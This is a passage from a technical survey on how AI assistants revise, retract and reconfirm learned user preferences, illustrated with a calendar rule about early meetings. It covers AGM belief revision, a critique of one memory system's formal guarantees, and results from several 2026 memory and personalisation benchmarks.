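In a real assistant, the links would be harder to get. The researchers supplied them in every case and leave open how a system would infer them from raw text. Every case also had the same chain of three memories, and the new evidence affected all three, so the test can't show whether PACMI withdraws too much. It might, because unlike Doyle's system, it doesn't check whether a conclusion has other support. If the user had once said they like to write before ten, the assistant would still verify the conclusion about writing, unnecessarily. PACMI also demotes the calendar blocks more than the conclusion that led to them, although the user may have come to rely on the blocks. The assistant should probably ask before removing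 them.

### Minimal change and the AGM theory

Truth maintenance traces the effects of giving up a belief, but the agent first has to decide which belief to give up. The standard theory of this choice is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. Its principle of minimal change is that the agent should accept the new information, stay consistent and otherwise keep as many of its beliefs as possible.

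Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, describe three operations. Expansion adds a belief, contraction removes one, and revision adds a belief while removing whatever conflicts with it. For a set of beliefs $K$ and a new belief $\alpha$, revision combines the other two:

$$K * \alpha = (K - \neg\alpha) + \alpha.$$

The agent first removes the belief that $\alpha$ is false, along with enough other beliefs that the remaining ones no longer imply it. It then adds $\alpha$.

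Suppose the assistant believes that the user never takes meetings before 10:00 and that Thursday's client call is at 9:00. It concludes that the user won't take the call, but the user does. Either the rule is wrong or the call was later, and minimal change doesn't determine which belief to give up. AGM therefore needs a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant the agent should be to give them up. AGM theorists call this ranking "epistemic entrenchment", which is unrelated to the process that keeps stale rules in force. As Almeida and Casals note, the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain the ranking from users or data.

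AGM also assumes that the facts stay the same while the agent learns about them. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* contrasts revision with update, which deals with a changing world. In their example, a database says that Table 7 is in Office 1, and a new entry places it in Office 2. Under revision, the old entry was false, whereas under update it was true until someone moved the table. For a learned rule, revision means marking the old rule as retracted, and update means marking it as superseded.

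Friedman and Halpern also show that much of the difference depends on how the agent words its beliefs. "The user avoids early meetings" can become false when the user changes their mind. If the agent instead records "The user avoided early meetings in March", a later change of mind doesn't affect that belief, and contrary evidence about March would mean it was wrong all along. A store with dated versions can therefore hold both an old preference and a new one without contradiction.

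However, the assistant can't tell from dates which of the two has happened. Under update, it attributes a surprising observation to a recent change. If the user takes a 9:00 call today, the assistant would infer that the user has just stopped minding early meetings, even if they never minded them.

### Testing Kumiho's formal guarantees

Park's memory system, Kumiho, is an attempt to apply AGM to agent memory. It keeps every version of a record and uses a movable tag to mark the current one. When a user who preferred warm tones says they now prefer cool ones, Kumiho adds a new version, links it to the old one and moves the tag. To undo the change, it moves the tag back. The tag's history also shows which version was current on any past date. If another record, such as the choice of an earth-tone palette, depends on the old preference, Kumiho can find it and leave the agent to reconsider it.

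Park claims that these operations satisfy five of AGM's basic postulates and two others that Hansson proposed for finite stores. They clearly satisfy "success", which requires the new belief to be present after the revision, because the tag points to it. But several of the other claims fail or mean very little.

The "vacuity" postulate requires the agent to keep all its old beliefs if the new one doesn't contradict them. Park's logic treats every stored statement as independent, so no two can contradict each other, and the agent should keep both "prefers cool tones" and "prefers warm tones". In Park's own example, though, Kumiho drops the old preference. A limit of one active preference per topic would make the two incompatible, but Park acknowledges that the logic can't express such limits. The same independence makes the "consistency" postulate trivial, since even a store that kept both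 preferences as current would satisfy it.

The user wanted the old colour preference dropped, so breaking the postulate is harmless there. It would do harm if the assistant deleted "no colleagues before 10:00" after learning that overseas clients may book from 9:00. The two rules are compatible, so vacuity requires keeping the older one.

Under Hansson's "relevance" requirement, withdrawing one belief may remove a second only if the second helps to imply the first. Kumiho can store several beliefs in one version and withdraws them all together. Suppose one version records that the user takes no meetings before 10:00 and keeps Fridays free. Withdrawing the morning rule also withdraws the Friday rule, even though the Friday rule doesn't help to imply it. Park concedes that adding the second belief back wouldn't restore the first, but counts it as relevant because both were in the same version.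 Sharing a version doesn't satisfy the formal requirement. Kumiho fails Hansson's other requirement, "core-retainment", for the same reason.

Park deliberately rejects another AGM postulate, "recovery", which says that withdrawing a belief and then adding it back should restore all the original beliefs. In the example, adding back the rule about mornings would not restore the one about Fridays. Park argues that only an explicit rollback should restore it, and other theorists have also questioned the postulate. But the failure again comes from storing the two rules together. If each version holds a single belief, which Park offers as an option, withdrawing one rule leaves the others in place, so relevance and recovery both hold. Park claims that Kumiho satisfies relevance and violates recovery, but it can't do both with independent statements like these.

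Kumiho passed all 49 of Park's automated tests, but passing them doesn't fix the flaws in its proofs. Its versions and movable tags remain a practical way to restore a rule, but its formal guarantees are not good evidence that it will keep the right rules when something changes.

### Where new evidence comes from

Even a store that satisfied every AGM postulate could handle learned rules badly, because AGM does not represent where beliefs come from. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* lists as an assumption of the theory that an agent's beliefs have no structure beyond their logical content. A rule that the user typed therefore has the same standing as one that the assistant guessed from three refusals, unless the ranking separates them. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) adds that AGM leaves out what becomes true through the revision itself. An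 AGM agent that changed 10:00 to 8:30 would have no belief that 8:30 had replaced 10:00, and rollback needs that information.

Kumiho does record such links, but doesn't use them to decide which beliefs to give up. Park suggests that an agent might rank preferences by how recent they are, facts by how much evidence supports them, and inferences by a confidence score. A learned rule is both a preference and an inference, so it is unclear which ranking would apply.

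AGM also requires the agent to accept whatever it has just learned. According to *Belief Revision and Rational Inference*, this is clearly not right in every situation, and the theory assumes that the agent has good reason to prefer the new information. That assumption is usually reasonable when the user corrects a rule directly. It is much less reasonable when a language model infers from a single 9:00 call that the user no longer minds early meetings, because the assistant would then give up the 10:00 rule after every exception. Unlike AGM, Qin and Lu's "contest" operation records the new inference as an alternative and keeps the old rule in force until something settles the conflict.

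## Telling a changed preference from an exception

When a user departs from a stored rule, the assistant has to work out why, because each of the four causes calls for a different edit. Suppose the user takes a 9:00 call despite the rule "no meetings before 10:00".

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Right edit | Later 9:00 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken inference | The three refusals had another explanation, such as dentist's appointments, or the log shows that the user took early meetings at the time | Retract the rule and recheck whatever the assistant concluded from it | The user takes them, and always would have |
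| Changed preference | The refusals still look like good evidence, but something has happened since, such as a new job, or the user now accepts early meetings of several kinds | Mark the rule as superseded and add the new one with its date | The user takes most of them |
| Exception | Something sets this call apart, such as a contract about to expire, or the user says "just this once" | Leave the rule unchanged and log the call as a one-off | The user declines them |
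| Boundary case | The call differs in kind from every case behind the rule, because no overseas client had asked before | Ask the user, then redraw the scope, for example "except with overseas clients" | The user follows whatever they decided |

The assistant has to look for this evidence in different places. The old refusals can show that the inference was mistaken, later events can show that the preference changed, and the details of the call can show that it is an exception. A gap in the log is the sign of a boundary case. An assistant that compares the new call only with the rule's wording lacks most of this information.

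Confusing a changed preference with a mistaken inference does little harm to future bookings, because the assistant ends the rule either way. Confusing a change with an exception is worse. An assistant that treats a change as an exception keeps a stale rule, and one that makes the opposite mistake discards a good rule.

Language models do poorly at this kind of diagnosis. In *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) had models choose whether to use a stored memory, ignore it, update it or ask the user. They built 40 sets of four cases in which the request is identical and only the user's history differs, so the right choice depends on the history. Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly in 44% of cases and GPT-OSS-120B in 55%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Both rarely got all four cases in a set right.

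These are older open-weight models and the cases are synthetic, so stronger models may do better. The models also had trouble choosing the right action after being told which state the memory was in, such as "underspecified". Llama still chose the wrong action in 47% of cases and GPT-OSS in 35%, though the prompt didn't explain which action went with which state.

### Changes that follow from events

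Users often change their preferences without telling the assistant. Someone who becomes a chief executive, for example, may start wanting direct advice instead of philosophical discussion. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer such changes.

The study simulated 360 users, each with about six months of conversation. The researchers first decided how each user's preferences would change and then had language models write conversations to match, so they know every preference at every point and the event behind each change. The user mentions the event without stating the new preference, although later conversations sometimes express it. Each of the 4,245 questions offers five replies that reflect different preferences, including the old one if the preference has changed.

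In one example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup likes the assistant to comfort her with stories. After a fire at her restaurant and other events, she comes to prefer step-by-step plans. She later asks for "a confidence jolt" before a radio debate. The correct reply gives her three steps for the next day. The outdated reply follows her earlier preference and tells her a story.

Real people might not change in this way after a fire. As a check, the researchers gave three annotators 60 questions, along with the old preference and what the user said about the event. The majority picked the intended new preference for 87% of the questions, so people can infer most of the changes, but not all.

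The best of the 25 models in the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which could happen because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and all chose the old preference more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. Both effects were small, however. Accuracy was 2.7 points lower on average for changed preferences, and the old preference accounted for 29% of wrong answers, compared with an expected 25%.

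A model that gives the outdated reply may have missed the relevant conversations (a retrieval failure) or read them without inferring the change (an update failure). To separate the two, Li and colleagues took 200 questions and kept only the parts of the history about the old preference, the event and the new preference.

| What the model receives | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
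| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | about 49% | about 69% |
| Notes that an agent using the model wrote from the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so finding the evidence was not the main obstacle. Stating the change helped a great deal, which suggests that Astra was failing to update the preference. Even with the change stated, Astra got about half the questions wrong, so it also had trouble choosing a reply that suited the preference.

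Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52% to between 40% and 43% when it received only the ten passages from the history most similar to the question, or only the ten most recent ones. A keyword search found the conversation about the event slightly less often than a random draw would have (18.5% against 22.1%). Someone describing a new job, for example, rarely mentions how they like to receive advice, so the search usually has nothing to match.

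*TransMem* (2026) proposes storing each change as a record that links the old preference to the new one, so that the model doesn't have to infer the relation from separate snippets. The added sentence in HorizonBench helped, which suggests that such records would too, but a model would have to notice a change before it could record it. The note-taking agent in the table had instructions to record changed preferences but still did worse than a model that read the conversations directly.

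An assistant also shouldn't infer a changed preference from every event. Li and colleagues had 160 people rate six preferences that a planned experience might affect, before the experience and again two weeks later. For 17.5% of the 470 experiences, two to five of the six ratings changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Many planned experiences are presumably milder than a new job, but an event alone is still usually a reason to mark a rule as contested rather than replace it.

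### Events that undermine a stored belief

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem it calls implicit conflict, in which a new message makes an old belief invalid without openly contradicting it. In the paper's example, a user who cycles to work every day later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning this week's commute should no longer suggest the bike.

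In that case, news about the user's health affects a belief about commuting. Other cases involve only one attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. For each of 400 scenarios, the benchmark tests whether the system recognises that the old belief is out of date. It also tests whether the system resists a request that assumes the belief still holds, such as one for a maintenance plan for the daily bike ride, and whether it adapts its answer to a request that mentions neither the old belief nor the new information, such as one for a commute plan. Each cell in the table gives the figure for conflicts within one attribute, then the figure for conflicts between attributes.

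| System | Recognises | Resists | Adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% |
| CUPMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% |

Gemini usually recognised an outdated belief when asked about it, but mostly went along with a user who took the belief for granted. An assistant could easily make the same mistake with a learned rule. If a colleague writes "I know she doesn't do mornings", the message matches the outdated rule, and the assistant may not check whether the rule still holds.

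Memory systems failed mainly when they compared new evidence with old. LightMem, the best of the five existing systems tested, found the outdated record among its three closest matches for 60.5% of the new messages that should have changed that record. It marked only 3.3% of those records as needing an update.

CUPMem, Chao and colleagues' own prototype, makes this comparison more explicitly. When a session arrives, a model reviews old records on the same topic and on topics that the new information might affect. For each record, the model keeps it, marks it as stale, replaces it, or marks the current value as unknown. The last option suits learned rules well. If the calendar user takes a new job, the assistant can stop relying on the 10:00 rule without guessing the new hours. This review raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, though the system still adapted its answers in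 fewer than half of cases.

All 400 scenarios contain a real conflict, so the scores don't measure how often CUPMem would retire a rule that still holds. In one of the benchmark's examples, a user who has settled in Portland later mentions that dry heat drove a bark scorpion indoors and into their boot. The intended conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday. Similarly, the broken leg that interrupts the cycling routine will heal, but none of CUPMem's four labels sets a date for the routine to return.

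### Rules that hold but don't fit the case

When a case is an exception, the assistant should leave the rule unchanged but must not apply it to that case. To test this directly, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) wrote 1,227 pairs of situations for *PairPref*. The user's preference and request are the same in both situations of a pair, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. For example, a user who insists on single-origin coffee brewed by hand asks what to buy at a market. In one situation they have enough credit on their wristband for it, and in the other they can afford only coffee from the self-serve urn.

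Eight models took the test both by choosing from four written replies and by writing their own. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Choosing: didn't use the preference when it fitted | Choosing: used it when it didn't fit | Writing: used it in both situations | Writing: both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.6% | 11.5% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.8% | 14.7% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
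| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21.1% | 22.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 24.9% | 57.4% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

When choosing a reply, six of the eight models underused the preference more often than they overused it, but when writing their own answers, all eight used the preference in both situations in at least 71% of pairs. In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 chose the correct reply when it saw the options, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and go to another coffee shop later. A calendar assistant that made the same mistake would follow the rule by offering the overseas client 11:00 next week, and the user would lose the call.

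The exact rates depend on how the researchers scored the answers. Another language model judged whether each answer relied on the preference, explicitly or implicitly. Lu, Wu and Zhang also excluded pairs in which an answer offered both options without choosing, which contributed to the loss of 6% to 18% of pairs, depending on the model. Some users would welcome an answer such as "11:00, or 9:00 if that's the only time the client can do".

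Better retrieval won't solve this problem, because the preference is on topic in both situations. A classifier that saw only the preference and the request approved the preference for both situations in 99.4% of pairs. Reducing the number of memories from 16 to five didn't consistently help either.

With a stricter prompt stating that a preference can be true without applying to the present case, Claude Opus 5 misused the preference in 3.6% of cases instead of 11.5% when choosing replies. But seven of the eight models also used the preference less often when it did apply. The general warning tested by Xiang and colleagues had a similar drawback. In written answers, the stricter prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's share of fully correct pairs from 17.9% to only 26.8%.

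### What the prompt and the record cannot show

In all these tests, the text contains some clue to the right answer. But if the user changes their mind and doesn't mention anything related to it, there may be no clue. For example, if a client asks for a 9:00 meeting and the recorded rule is "no meetings before 10:00", the request and the record look the same whether the rule is valid or stale. *RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what any assistant can do without such a clue.

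Suppose the assistant decides only from the request and the retrieved record. Let $p$ be the share of requests that look the same in both states, and let $q$ be the share of those requests that fall in the rarer state. Let $\Delta$ be the cost of an action when the rule is valid plus its cost when the rule is stale, for whichever action makes this sum smallest. The average loss per request is then at least

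$$p\,q\,\Delta.$$

For example, suppose half of early requests look the same whether or not the rule is stale, the rule is stale for 20% of those, and a wrong decision has a loss of 1. Any decision is wrong in one of the two states, so $\Delta = 1$. The average loss is then at least $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 0.1$, which means the assistant gets at least one early request in ten wrong on average. Using a larger model or sometimes deciding at random can't lower this minimum, because the input for those requests doesn't show whether the rule is stale.

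The assistant can avoid this limit by using the outcomes of earlier decisions. Suppose a rule changes twice and feedback always arrives before a third request. An assistant that follows the latest outcome makes at most six mistakes, two at the start and two after each change, however many requests follow. This agrees with Liang and colleagues' earlier result about learning from corrections.

RegimeCouncil, Kang and colleagues' method, doesn't edit the record. At each request, it decides whether to show the record to the model or withhold it. To learn from an earlier request, it compares how well the model did with the record and how well it would have done without it. Three components then make the decision:

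- The Local Advisor looks at the latest outcome for the same fact, and recommends the record only if it helped.
- The Global Advisor adds up the 32 latest outcomes for all facts, and recommends the record if the total is positive.
- The Meta Governor follows the Local Advisor unless the Global Advisor would have done better over the eight latest outcomes.

The two advisors suit different kinds of change. If the user stops minding early meetings, only that rule is stale. A new job may make the rules about meetings, travel and lunch stale at the same time, so when one of them fails, the agent has reason to doubt the others.

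In the main tests, the method was 5 to 7 points more accurate than the better of the two advisors on requests where they disagreed, but only about 2 points more accurate overall. It did better than either advisor in all 30 test settings. These tests were about facts, with explicit dates removed, and the system updated its records only in infrequent batches. When updates arrived promptly, using the record every time was enough and gave 93% accuracy.

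The method also needs better feedback than a calendar assistant would usually get. Kang and colleagues assume that the outcome of every decision arrives within a fixed time and correctly shows whether the record helped. When 10% of the feedback was wrong, the median advantage on disagreements fell from 7.3 points to 1.0. In the test with the fewest facts, the default version did worse than the better advisor when feedback took eight or more requests to arrive. A variant that relied more on the Global Advisor stayed ahead.

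If the assistant declines a 9:00 call and the user never hears about it, the assistant doesn't find out whether declining was right. In one mode, RegimeCouncil can learn without comparing two answers, and it goes against its own decision in about 5% of cases. A calendar assistant that did this would occasionally book an early meeting to find out whether the user objects. This would at least break the self-confirming loop, but asking the user is usually more considerate when memory can't settle a conflict.

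### When the latest statement should win

The Local Advisor relies only on the latest outcome, so it treats an exception like a changed preference. If the user complains that the assistant declined an important 9:00 call, it will withhold the 10:00 rule at the next early request, even if that request comes from a colleague. The user then has to object again to bring the rule back. Because the record is intact, the mistake need not last beyond one request.

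A store that always keeps the latest statement makes this mistake last longer, because it overwrites the earlier record. The policy works well for facts that a user states outright, where it matched TEPA in Zhou and colleagues' tests. In their test with changing user preferences, it was right only 68.6% of the time overall, compared with 83.7% for the agent with no memory (though another of the paper's figures implies about 91% for that agent). Accuracy rose to 86.3% when the researchers added a step that tried out each new value before adopting it, which suggests that the policy had been adopting many values that shouldn't have become rules.

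With the calendar rule, the result depends on what the user says or does:

| What happens | What the policy does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I start earlier now, book me from 8:30" | Replaces 10:00 with 8:30 | Right |
| "I never minded early meetings" | Removes the limit | Right for future bookings, though the history may wrongly show a change |
| "9:00 on Thursday is fine" | Replaces 10:00 with 9:00 | Wrong: an exception has become a rule |
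| "Overseas clients can have 9:00" | Replaces 10:00 with 9:00, unless the store files rules by type of client | Wrong for colleagues |
| The user starts a new job and doesn't mention meetings | Nothing | Possibly stale |

HorizonBench tests the situation in the last row. The latest statement about a preference can be out of date even when the store has tracked every statement correctly.

The policy does worst when the software treats a user's action as a statement. If most departures from a rule are temporary, as Kim and colleagues' book ratings suggest, most of the rule changes the software makes this way will be wrong. An explicit statement such as "book me from 8:30" nearly always reflects a real change, so the software has no reason to wait for more evidence.

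*LifeFuse-Mem* (2026) calls the error in the third row "temporary overwrite", in which a system stores a temporary assumption in the same place as a lasting fact and loses the fact. The paper proposes storing the two separately, so that the assistant can follow "9:00 on Thursday" until Thursday and then return to the 10:00 rule. In the tests, however, the system received labels marking which information was temporary. A real assistant would have to judge that itself, which is much the same task as telling an exception from a changed preference.

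The user's wording often helps to tell a changed preference from an exception. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) sets out rules for labelling what an agent should do with new information. The agent should store preferences that the user explicitly presents as lasting, and apply an instruction with a stated limit only within that limit. If the user hedges, or the scope or duration is unclear, the agent should ask. If doubt remains about whether to store something, it should choose the weaker commitment. Under these rules, "from now on" would justify replacing the 10:00 rule, "on Thursday" would justify only an exception for that day, and a bare "9:00 is fine" would call for a question.

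Making a store more cautious about new statements also makes it more likely to miss real changes. *DynamicMem* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, found that the mechanism that helps a system keep a stable fact often prevents it from adopting a changed one, and that no system it tested was best at both. One system, SimpleMem, merges frequent behaviour into summaries, so it tended to lose preferences that the user had stated only once. A calendar assistant built that way could keep "avoids early meetings", drawn from months of refusals, and lose the one message in which the user said they now start at 8:00.

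## Asking the user to reconfirm a rule

Reconfirmation means asking the user whether a stored rule still holds, or whether it applies to the current case. The assistant has to notice that it should ask, word the question, offer useful answer choices and turn the reply into the right change to its memory. It can make a mistake at each step, and some stale rules never prompt a question.

### When to ask

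Suppose an overseas client requests a 9:00 call and the user has a rule of "no meetings before 10:00". The assistant has reason to ask the user to reconfirm the rule if it is contested, or if none of the cases behind it involved an overseas client. The assistant should also consider asking for reconfirmation if the user has a new job, if it recently restored the rule after withdrawing it, or if it hasn't checked the rule for a long time. But it should ask only when the answer could change what it does. If the client is just as happy with 11:00, the assistant can follow the rule and leave the question for later.

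The question should also be one that only the user can answer. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* separates questions for the user from checks against an outside source. A restaurant's opening hours may have changed, but the user is not the authority on them. Similarly, the calendar assistant should look up the client's time zone itself and ask only about the rule.

Language models seem to miss the need to ask the user a question more often than the need to run a check. The benchmark's main test has 70 cases, of which 12 require a question and 18 require a check. Given only definitions of the possible actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised 6 of the 12 question cases and 16 of the 18 check cases, while Qwen3.5-9B recognised none of the question cases and 12 of the check cases. With each of the three prompts, all four models did better on checks than on questions, but only three of these 12 differences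 were statistically significant, none of them with a Claude model. When the models had to call a tool instead of naming an action, Gemma4-E4B never asked the user and wrote to memory 41 times, though the wording of the prompt had also changed.

An assistant doesn't need to ask the user about most new information. Among 36 cases drawn from real chats, human labellers found that 21 mattered only for the task at hand and just two required a question. In the main test, eight out of ten one-off corrections also needed no question. These samples are small, but they suggest that asking after every correction would mostly waste the user's time.

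### A good question and a bad one

A good question names the case, the rule and what the rule is based on:

> A client in Singapore has asked for a call at 9:00 on Thursday. I usually keep your calendar free before 10:00 because you declined three early invitations from colleagues in March. Should I accept?

The assistant then offers four answers: "yes, only this time", "yes, for overseas clients", "yes, and drop the rule" and "no". The user can also type something else.

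A bad question for the same case would be:

> You don't take meetings before 10:00, so I'll offer the client 11:00. Is that OK?

This question presents a guess as a fact and omits how weak the evidence is. It also doesn't tell the user that the client is overseas and may have no other free hour. "Yes" could mean that the rule is right or just that 11:00 works this time, and "no" could mean any of the three positive answers to the good question.

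*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar standard to score questions about preferences that depend on context. A question gets at most two points out of four if it asks about something related but not decisive. It gets three if it asks directly for the missing fact, and four if it also explains how the answer would change the advice. In the good question above, the list of answers provides much of that explanation.

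### What each answer writes to the store

| Answer | What happens to the call | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, only this time" | Accepted | A one-off exception in the log. The rule doesn't change, and the call doesn't count against it. |
| "Yes, for overseas clients" | Accepted | A narrower scope, "except with overseas clients", with the user's answer as evidence |
| "Yes, and drop the rule" | Accepted | The status "retracted", with the date and the answer |
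| "No" | The assistant offers a later time | A refusal of this call. The rule stays provisional. |
| No reply | The assistant falls back on a cautious choice | The date of the question. The rule stays contested. |

If the user says "drop the rule", the assistant should mark the rule's record as retracted rather than delete it, so that a later pass over the log doesn't produce the same rule again. The retracted record also helps the assistant recognise the rule when it is worded differently, as in the architecture example from Lu and colleagues.

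A user who says "Drop the rule" may mean that it was always wrong or that it is now out of date. The assistant stops applying the rule in either case, so it doesn't need to ask which right away. It should still recheck any conclusions it drew from the rule, such as the daily writing blocks. If the user adds "I start earlier now", the assistant should mark the rule "superseded".

A "no" is also easy to misread. The user may be keeping mornings free or may not want to speak to this client, so a single refusal is only modest evidence for extending the rule to all overseas clients. A missing reply is not evidence for anything, but some memory systems store ignored suggestions as accepted.

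### How an answer can mislead

A question can suggest its own answer. "You don't take meetings before 10:00, right?" invites a busy user to say yes. How much a yes should count depends on how often users would say it when it isn't true. Earlier, the remark about being at the desk by eight left the assistant with a belief of 0.46 that the user minds early meetings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of users who mind would confirm the rule however the assistant asked. If a neutral question also gets a yes from 10% of those who don't mind, a yes raises the belief to

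$$\frac{0.46 \times 0.95}{0.46 \times 0.95 + 0.54 \times 0.10} \approx 0.89.$$

If the leading question gets a yes from 50% of them, the belief rises only to 0.62. An assistant that records both answers as "confirmed by the user" treats a weak answer as a strong one. It may then treat a guess as a stated rule and stop looking for evidence against it. The record should therefore include the question as well as the reply.

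An accurate answer can also mislead if the assistant stores it too broadly. *The Memory Trap* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which this happens. Let $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the history $H$ justifies acting on a preference, and $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ the situations that the stored record $m$ says it covers. Overgeneralisation at writing time means that the record covers situations the history doesn't support:

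$$\mathrm{sc}(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset.$$

Overgeneralisation at reading time means that the agent acts on the record in a situation that neither the record nor the history covers.

Suppose the user answers "yes, take it", and the assistant writes "accepts calls at 9:00". If one early request in ten comes from this client, the record now also allows the other nine, which the user never considered. The assistant could instead write "accepted a 9:00 call with this client on Thursday" and later book a different client at 9:00. In that case the record is accurate, but the model misapplies it when reading it. Offering "only this time" as an answer can help prevent the overly broad record, but not the misreading of an accurate one.

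Qualifiers in a free-text reply are easy to lose. *Decision Context* (2026) gives the example of a correction that applies only "for enterprise clients", and points out that a correction made for one subject may not apply to others. If the user answers "fine for clients abroad", the assistant should store those words with the record so it can check any later rewording against them.

Software can stop overgeneralisation at reading time by comparing each action with the scope of the relevant rule. *TellOnce* (2026) describes this approach for coding agents. A user's correction becomes a rule with a scope, such as "this project", and the software checks the agent's work against it. Agents complied with 55.0% of the applicable preferences when they received all the rules as text, 54.0% when they received only the relevant ones, and 70.1% with scoped rules and checks during the work. Limiting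 the text to relevant rules made little difference, which suggests that the checks account for most of the improvement. A calendar program could likewise check that the client is overseas before it books a 9:00 call.

Users also often correct the assistant's actions without mentioning its memory, for example by replying "just book it". *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a process that searches recent sessions for such corrections. If a correction applies only to the current task, the system doesn't store it as a lasting memory, but may use it to correct or remove an older record that wrongly kept one-off information.

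### Why questions before acting are not enough

Even a well-worded question is no help if the assistant never asks it. Liang and colleagues, who compared known uncertainty with being confidently wrong, built an agent called PAHF (Personalized Agents from Human Feedback) to deal with both. PAHF works in three steps:

1. It searches its memory for preferences relevant to the request. If the request is ambiguous and it finds nothing useful, it asks one question and saves the answer.
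2. It acts on the request, its memory and any answer.
3. If the user corrects the action, a model decides whether the correction contains personal information and summarises it as a note. The software merges this with the most similar existing note if the two are close enough, and otherwise adds it as a new one.

The researchers tested the agent on two kinds of task with simulated users. In one, a household robot chose and placed objects for 40 users. In the other, an agent shopped for 20 users, choosing one of three products or none. The agent learned each user's preferences over five rounds with feedback, then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences and repeated both stages. The table shows the success rates in the tests, with GPT-4o as the agent.

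| Agent | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household test, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than an agent with no memory once preferences had changed. It had notes about what each user liked, so nothing seemed ambiguous and it rarely asked. Its prompt encouraged this with a worked example in which the agent has a stored note that the user's favourite drink is Coke and serves Coke without asking.

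In the shopping test, the same agent did much better than the one without memory. This may be because the researchers reversed the household preferences but reshuffled the shopping ones, so some of the old shopping notes were probably still correct.

The pattern held when the researchers changed the agent's model to GPT-4.1, changed the model that played the user, or used another database for the notes. PAHF scored highest each time, and in the household test, the agent that only asked questions always scored below the one without memory after the user's preferences changed. But adding questions to corrections raised the final scores by only 0.2 to 7.2 points. Questions helped mainly earlier, when an agent without them had to learn each preference by making a mistake.

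The proof behind this result also shows how many errors missing corrections can cause. Suppose a user changes one preference at a random point during $T$ requests, with every point equally likely. The requests look the same before and after the change, so an agent that gets no corrections has to guess when to switch. Its best choice is to switch halfway, which still leads to about $T/4$ errors on average, or 25 in 100 requests. An agent that is corrected after its first error, and switches then, makes only that one error.

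But the proof covers only agents that ask when they are unsure. An assistant that reconfirmed some rules at intervals, even when it was sure of them, could discover the change without making a mistake first. This is a good reason to let a rule's age trigger a question.

Corrections are also easier to use in these tests than in real life. The simulated users always see the result, and they announce when their preferences have changed. In one example, the user explains that they used to like herbal tea but now prefer coffee. A real user might say only "coffee, please", which could be an exception. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF has no specific way to handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback. Their measure of how often users had to give feedback counts a question and a correction the same way, so it doesn't show which bothers people more.

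### Conflicts that memory cannot settle

PAHF's tests always have a correct action. Yang and colleagues created the TANGLE benchmark for requests where the stored memories conflict and don't support any single answer. Its 541 cases cover 40 invented people and 46 aspects of life, from exercise to custody arrangements. Each request sounds ordinary but leaves out the fact that would settle the conflict.

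| Type of conflict | Cases | Example | Missing information | Average score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences that depend on context | 193 | A firefighter drinks on some evenings and abstains on others | Whether he has duty or an early commitment the next day | 14.8 / 15.0 |
| Behaviour that keeps switching | 121 | A retired man has started detailed budget tracking three times, and gave up sooner each time | Why he stops, and whether he wants to try again | 10.8 / 10.1 |
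| Sources that disagree | 227 | Two bank employees say that an account is a business account, but a printed summary calls it personal | The bank's formal classification | 11.9 / 11.6 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored every answer, and the last column gives their average scores in that order. The answers came from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and GPT-4o, all of which averaged less than 15.

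Any of the three types could occur with the 10:00 rule. The user may take early calls only from clients abroad, may keep trying an early start and giving it up, or may say one thing while their shared team calendar shows another.

The benchmark has two tracks. In the first, the answering model receives all 8 to 11 memories about the conflict and its background, mixed with six others on related topics. This tests how well it handles a conflict when it has all the evidence. In the second, the same facts appear in long conversations, about 48,000 tokens per person, and a memory system has to extract them first.

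The judges gave each answer up to four points on each of five measures. The next table shows the average scores for 60 cases in the first track, 20 of each of the three types. The last row is the total minus the other four rows.

| What the judges scored | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the conflict | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Explains its cause | 2.7 | 2.3 |
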